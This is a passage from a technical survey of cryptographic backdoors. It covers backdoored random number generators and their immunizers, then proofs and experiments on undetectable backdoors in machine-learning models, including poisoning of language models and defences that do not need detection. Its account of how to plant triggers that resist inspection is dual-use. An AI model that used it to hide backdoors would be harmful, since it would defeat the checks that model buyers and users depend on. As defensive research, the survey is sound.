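Someone who knows the factors of the Micali-Schnorr modulus can reverse RSA, but only from the complete result, and the generator's output lacks the 160 bits that become the next state. Davis and colleagues proved that the design stays secure with an ideal random permutation in place of RSA, even one that anyone can reverse, so a backdoor would have to exploit the algebra of RSA. They built such backdoors for two related generators. They also found that the standard allows weak exponents that let an attacker recover the state from a single block of Micali-Schnorr output. They could neither find a backdoor for the generator in general nor rule one out.

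They know of no product that uses it. That is only mildly reassuring, since researchers had also underestimated how widely companies used Dual EC.

### Backdoors that reach into the past

Dual EC's trapdoor lets the designer compute later outputs but not earlier ones. Dodis and colleagues built a generator with random seek, which lets the designer compute earlier outputs too. At each step, a pseudorandom bit decides whether the generator outputs an encryption of a fixed secret or a value computed from that secret and the step number. A designer who captures an encryption can compute every output of the second kind, so the attack works for about a quarter of all pairs of outputs. However, the generator is not forward-secure, because the secret stays in the state permanently and anyone who steals the state can also compute earlier outputs.

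Degabriele and colleagues showed that a generator can be forward-secure and still have such a backdoor, so a proof of forward security does not rule one out. They built forward-secure generators in which any single output gives the designer the initial state, and with it the whole sequence. The simplest one encrypts its state under the designer's public key and outputs the ciphertext. It then updates the state with a function that anyone can compute but only the designer can reverse, so someone who steals the current state cannot work back to earlier ones. The designer decrypts output number i and reverses the update i − 1 times to reach the initial state.

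Operating system generators usually also take in fresh randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes and disk accesses. Cryptographers want these generators to be robust. A robust generator stays secure when an attacker influences its inputs, and if an attacker learns its state, it recovers once it has taken in enough unpredictable input. The designer cannot predict the inputs either, so one might hope that fresh randomness would shut the designer out too.

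Degabriele and colleagues built a robust generator whose designer can recover outputs from before a refresh. After each refresh, the generator encrypts its state so that the designer can decrypt it, and it stores the k most recent ciphertexts. A pseudorandom bit decides whether it outputs ordinary pseudorandom data or the whole list of ciphertexts, re-randomised so that repeats can't be recognised. A designer who captures a list can decrypt the states from the last k refresh periods and compute the ordinary outputs from those periods. For a given pair of captured and target outputs within this range, the attack works about a quarter of the time.

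The generator needs a large state to hold all these ciphertexts, and Degabriele and colleagues proved that some cost of this kind is unavoidable. Take a series of past states, numbered 0 to j, with enough new entropy between each one and the next. After seeing a later output, the designer's remaining uncertainty about the series is at least

(j + 1)/2 · log(1/ε) − min(n, l) bits,

where n is the length of the state, l is the length of an output, and ε is roughly the best advantage an attacker can get against the generator's robustness. The first term grows with every state in the series, but the output can remove no more than min(n, l) bits. If ε is 2^−80 and the state has 256 bits, each past state adds 40 bits of uncertainty. Ten states add 400, which leaves the designer at least 144 bits short.

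This limit holds for any trapdoor and any amount of computing power, but only if the designer wants every state in the series. One old state or a few old outputs may be enough to read somebody's messages. Degabriele and colleagues left open whether similar limits hold for old outputs, or for the states that follow a future refresh.

### Hashing the outputs

The best response to a suspicious generator is to stop using it, but the generator may be part of a sealed device, or a standard may require it. The user can still apply some function to the outputs before using them. Dodis and colleagues call this function an immunizer and consider three models:

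- Public: the designer knows the function before designing the generator.
- Semi-private: the function includes a random salt, which the designer learns only after finishing the design.
- Private: the designer never learns the random value.

A hash function such as SHA-256 seems an obvious choice, since the designer would see only hashes and could not reverse them. In the public model this fails, because the designer can build a generator that takes the hash into account:

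1. The generator encrypts part of its state to the designer, which gives a ciphertext of L bits.
2. For output number i, it draws a candidate from an ordinary PRG and hashes it. If the first bit of the hash equals bit i of the ciphertext, it outputs the candidate. Otherwise it draws another. This takes two tries on average.
3. The user hashes each output, as planned.
4. After L outputs, the designer reads the ciphertext from the first bits of the hashes, decrypts it and computes all later outputs.

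The ciphertext's bits look random, so the selection leaves no visible bias. The generator can also stop after 40 tries per bit, and a 2048-bit ciphertext would still arrive damaged only about once in 500 million runs. The attack works even against a random oracle, and against a user who cuts off most of each output instead of hashing it. A standards committee would probably ask why the specification contained such a loop, but the attack rules out any proof that a fixed function makes every generator safe.

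With a salt, the generator cannot test its candidates, because it cannot predict which hash the user will apply. The proof that a salt is enough cannot assume that outputs look random to the designer, who has the trapdoor. Dodis and colleagues rely instead on the fact that outputs rarely repeat. If two runs from fresh states often gave the same output at step i, anyone could distinguish the generator from a random source by running a second copy and comparing. For n-bit outputs, the probability of a match is therefore at most δ + 1/2^n. Even someone with the trapdoor can guess an output with probability at most the square root of this bound, and a designer who cannot guess the output cannot compute its salted hash.

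If the hash is a random oracle, the designer's advantage in telling q hashed outputs from random bits is at most

δ + q²/2^n + q_G/2^k + q · q_A · √(δ + 1/2^n).

- δ + q²/2^n covers the chance that two of the q outputs are the same, so that the same hash appears twice.
- q_G/2^k is the chance that the generator, which makes q_G queries to the oracle, happens to use the right k-bit salt in one of them.
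- q · q_A · √(δ + 1/2^n) is the chance that the designer, who makes q_A queries, hits one of the unhashed outputs.

If none of these things happens, the hashed outputs are truly random to the designer.

The square root makes the guarantee weaker than it looks. Suppose δ is 2^−128, n is 256, and the designer sees 2^20 outputs and makes 2^40 queries. The last term is then 2^−4, or 1/16, which is a poor guarantee, although the best attack may do much worse than this. For Dual EC, δ is about 1/100, so the bound exceeds 1 after ten queries and guarantees nothing. A salted hash would probably still protect Dual EC, because Dual EC's outputs repeat far less often than δ allows.

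In the private model, a pseudorandom function with a secret key is a safe immunizer, but a user who trusts such a function could use it as the generator instead. Simpler secret functions can fail. If the user XORs every output with the same secret string (adding them bit by bit without carrying), the string cancels out when the designer XORs two consecutive outputs. A generator designed to exploit this can leak its state through the result, one bit at a time.

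### Two generators, new parameters and fresh entropy

Dodis and colleagues also proved the salted hash secure without a random oracle, but only by assuming that the hash function is a "universal computational extractor", a strong and fairly new assumption. In 2023, Ball, Dodis and Goldin showed in *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* that no standard "black-box" proof can derive the security of a salted immunizer from an efficiently falsifiable assumption. An efficient test can confirm when someone has broken an assumption of this more ordinary kind, such as the hardness of factoring.

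Ball and colleagues then looked at running two copies of the generator from independent states and combining their outputs, which needs no salt. Hashing the two outputs together is secure if the hash is a random oracle, because each copy runs without access to the other's output and so can't tailor its own to steer the hash. XOR, the simplest way to combine them, is not secure. The designer can make the generator output only encryptions of 0, under a scheme where the secret key can still be used to recognise the XOR of two such encryptions. The limit on proofs also applies here to any function that depends strongly on both inputs, including all the usual hash functions. They left open whether some less natural function could avoid it.

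The idea of combining several generators came from work on corrupted implementations. In *Generic Semantic Security against a Kleptographic Adversary*, Russell, Tang and colleagues wanted encryption that stays secure when the attacker supplies the software. One of their proposals takes a single bit from each of many generators and joins the bits. Ball and colleagues object that this works only for generators that run once. If each generator were a version of Dual EC that released its usual output one bit per step, the joined bits would eventually contain the full output of every generator, and the designer could attack each one as before.

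Most recent work on corrupted implementations uses the term "algorithm substitution attack", which Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway introduced in 2014. In the survey *SoK*, Yeh (2025) proposes a single definition that covers both these attacks and traditional kleptography.

Another approach is to change the parameters instead of the outputs. In *Cliptography*, Russell, Tang, Yung and Zhou have the generator hash the public key it receives and use the result as its key. A trapdoor that worked for a large share of all possible keys would break the honest generator too, so the designer is very unlikely to be able to exploit the new key. With Dual EC, this would mean hashing the supplied Q to a new point, much like NIST's unused procedure for deriving Q from a seed. The attack on public immunizers concerns only functions of the output, so it doesn't apply here. But the user has to be able to change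 the parameters, and Ball and colleagues note that this is often impossible with hardware or proprietary software.

*Applications of Certified Randomness* (2025) proposes a way to add entropy that the designer of a backdoored generator could not have planned for. In certified randomness, a user sends unpredictable challenges to an untrusted quantum computer and checks that its answers contain new randomness. Under the proposal, the challenges would come from the suspect generator. The answers should remain unpredictable even to a designer who can predict every challenge, because their entropy comes from the quantum computer.

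## Proofs about undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models

A company that pays someone else to train a machine-learning model has to trust the trainer, much as the buyer of a sealed chip has to trust the manufacturer. The model computes its answers from a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts to fit example data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a dishonest trainer could keep secret control of the model. In their example, a bank outsources the training of a model that decides on loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has held back, but this reveals little about rare inputs. The trainer could then charge applicants to learn how to get a loan approved by slightly changing the amount they request.

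### Querying a model and reading its weights

Like Young and Yung's definition of a SETUP, theirs compares an honest algorithm with an altered one. The honest training algorithm produces a model. The altered one produces a model and a secret key, with which the trainer can turn an input into a slightly different one that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if the models from the two algorithms are computationally indistinguishable, which depends on what the observer can see:

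- A black-box undetectable backdoor stays hidden from an observer who can submit inputs and see the answers, but cannot look inside the model.
- A white-box undetectable backdoor stays hidden from an observer who has the complete model, including every weight.

The black-box theorem covers every training algorithm and assumes only that one-way functions exist. Its proof uses digital signatures. The altered model behaves like the original unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the trainer can produce. Nobody else can feasibly find even one input on which the two models disagree, and seeing many such inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one. However, the model contains a routine that checks signatures, and someone who reads the weights may find it. The result resembles Young and Yung's chips, in which a reverse-engineer can see the backdoor but not use it.

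The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, those that use random Fourier features. The first layer of such a model consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the second layer learns from the data. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern in one secret direction. Adding the key to an input then reverses the sign of the first layer's features, which reverses the model's answer. The proof shows that anyone who could efficiently tell these numbers from honestly drawn ones could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers could not feasibly solve these problems. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for a simple neural network with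 one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

These theorems limit what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose an honest training algorithm always produced robust models, whose answers never change when the input changes slightly. If that algorithm had an undetectable backdoor, the backdoored models would almost always pass any efficient test that the honest ones pass, even though every input to a backdoored model has a nearby input that produces the wrong answer. Further training may not remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes it. They left open whether white-box undetectable backdoors can also survive further training.

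### A hidden backdoor that others can match

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the random-features version with ordinary numerical software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). (Collins gives an NSA e-mail address.) In their main experiment, the backdoored model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. Adding the real key to an input changed the prediction in 86.9% of cases, compared with 48.9% for a random fake key. With a different parameter setting, the real key changed the prediction in at least 99.8% of cases, while the fake key still changed it in about half.

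Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests on the weights and predictions, and none found a significant difference between the backdoored model and a clean one. This is weak evidence that the backdoor is well hidden. To check the tests' sensitivity, they also compared two independently made clean models, where they expected a sensitive test to find some difference, but none of the tests did. The models were also small, with at most 128 input coordinates, and nobody has shown that the lattice problems are hard at that size.

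The fake key's success rate suggests another weakness, because if a random change reverses about half of all predictions, an outsider should need only a few tries to reverse any particular one. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the 2022 paper never analysed what people without the key could do. They report that an efficient attacker without the key can outperform the trainer of a random-features model. Although the backdoor is concealed, it is therefore not a SETUP, which must also be exclusive to whoever planted it.

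### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues published their own construction in July 2026. It works for networks with many layers, under three constraints:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a fixed random matrix, which compresses n numbers to a smaller number m. Training never changes this matrix.
- The remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.
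- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

Bogdanov and colleagues proved that every efficient training algorithm for such networks has a backdoored version whose models are statistically close to the honest ones, even for an observer who has all the weights. The total variation distance between the two is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This distance is the largest advantage any observer can have in telling the models apart, however much computing power they use. Unlike the 2022 guarantee, this one would still hold if someone found a fast algorithm for lattice problems. They need the lattice assumption only to show that nobody else can use the backdoor.

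In another respect their guarantee is weaker, because the usual computational definition requires the observer's advantage to be negligible, whereas their bound of √(m/n) shrinks slowly. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the bound is 0.1. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that an efficient observer can achieve an advantage of roughly this order.

In the proof, the trainer first chooses a secret vector z and then a random matrix that almost cancels it, meaning that multiplying z by the matrix gives nearly zero. This favors matrices that almost cancel many vectors, but only slightly, because the number of such vectors varies little between random matrices. An honestly chosen matrix almost certainly has such vectors too, but finding one is infeasible.

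The trainer can add z to any input and get a different input with almost the same output. For everyone else, finding any two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close is infeasible, and the trainer's advantage grows exponentially with n/m. Unlike the backdoor in the 2022 paper, this one does not let the trainer choose the answer. The trainer could still cause a false match, or make a harmful input look like a harmless one to the network. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use, in which a trainer reveals z to prove who trained the model. Anyone could check the proof with two queries.

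In May 2026, two groups extended the 2022 approach to modern image networks. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) proved white-box undetectability, but only in comparison with a clean model with random noise added to its weights. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjectured white-box undetectability but did not prove it.

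### Backdoors that enter through poisoned data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is compatible with these theorems because its result covers a different class of attacks, in which the attacker plants a backdoor through training examples. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and pairs those inputs with a harmful response and all others with a normal one. The result applies only if the rule reaches the model through these labels alone, so the random numbers and starting weights must not depend on it. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker wants the backdoor to work. Both constructions from 2022 fall outside this class because the trainer alters either the random numbers or the model itself. Bogdanov and colleagues' construction also falls outside it.

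A training procedure that installs a rule from labelled examples is an algorithm for learning that rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. If no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from examples, the attacker cannot install it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attackers' models classified 86–94% of new inputs correctly, and the defenders' reconstructions classified 85–93% correctly. When the rule was based on a hard lattice-type problem, both scored about 50%, which is chance. The attackers' models had learned to separate most of their training examples but had not learned the rule behind them.

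A defender can't use these results to determine whether a model has a backdoor. Kaneko proves that the defender can reconstruct the rule, and explicitly treats detection as a separate problem. A defender who already has correctly labelled triggers has little need of a detector, and one who has only the model must find triggers first. Kaneko tried to find them with an existing search tool, on rules that required several fixed strings to appear together. The tool produced good enough examples for up to eight strings, but most runs failed with ten.

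### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may not need to detect the backdoor. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) treat the supplied model as a black box and use its answers to compute safer ones.

Suppose the correct outputs are close to a linear function of the input. To estimate the output for an input x, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with x, runs the model on both, and extends the line through the two outputs to x. Each point, taken alone, is a typical random input. A model with good average accuracy is accurate on almost all such inputs, even if the attacker has corrupted its outputs at and near x. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates.

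The defender needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number n of input coordinates. Learning the function from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n. However, errors grow by a factor proportional to n, and the attacker can still steer the answer within that larger margin. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version of the defence reduces this growth and removes any systematic bias.

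Another version produces a whole clean model when a limited number of simple patterns account for the correct answers, as in a shallow decision tree. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength from fresh data, so the attacker's choices no longer affect the result.

These guarantees have two conditions. The first is that the supplied model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of samples. The second is that the true answers must belong to a suitable family, such as nearly linear functions, and the inputs must follow a known distribution. The defender generally has to take the second condition on trust, and no method can work for every distribution. Nobody has shown that this condition holds for the tasks of large image or language models, and Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary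 evidence that such methods could work on real models.

Like the immunizers for random number generators, the method works without detecting the backdoor and uses randomness that the designer could not plan for (a salt for the generators, random query points for the models). But a generator's outputs only have to be unpredictable, so the user can hash them. Hashing a model's answers would destroy them, so the defender has to recover the correct answer instead, which is possible only because the ground truth has a known structure.

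The 2022 paper uses "immunization" for a simpler defence, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. A trainer who knows the noise level can design a trigger that needs a larger change, much as the designer of a generator can work around a hash function known in advance.

### How far the comparison with Dual EC holds

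In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues called Young and Yung's work on kleptography "prescient" for using cryptography to insert backdoors, and cited Dual EC as a reason for concern about standardised cryptosystems. They did not compare these designs with their own in detail. Bogdanov and colleagues mention neither kleptography nor Dual EC in their account of related work.

As with Dual EC, the maker of a backdoored model keeps a key that outsiders cannot feasibly compute from the weights, and inspecting the weights does not establish whether anyone has such a key. Bogdanov and colleagues' matrix is the closest parallel. A suitable z, like d in Dual EC, almost certainly exists even when the trainer is honest, so finding one by brute force would not show whether the trainer planted a backdoor. However, the matrix's concealment is only approximate, while Dual EC's can be perfect. The random-features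 backdoor is less secure because its weights contain a pattern that honestly trained weights lack, which a future advance on lattice problems could expose.

Someone who knows Dual EC's d only has to eavesdrop, but the holder of a model's key has to give the model an altered input, which can leave evidence. Collins and colleagues point out that an investigator could find the same change recurring across otherwise unrelated inputs in stored logs. With random features, anyone who sees a single input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other.

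A trained model also has no short public constant like Q that someone could generate again in the open, since its weights depend on the data and on every step of training. The nearest equivalent is the randomness used in training, which is all that the dishonest trainer alters in the random-features and matrix constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the client could supply this randomness, or several servers could generate it jointly, and the trainer could then prove that the training followed the agreed algorithm. But producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training. The approach also suits only clients who know which algorithm they want and need someone else's computers to run it, because a client who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed algorithm to check against.
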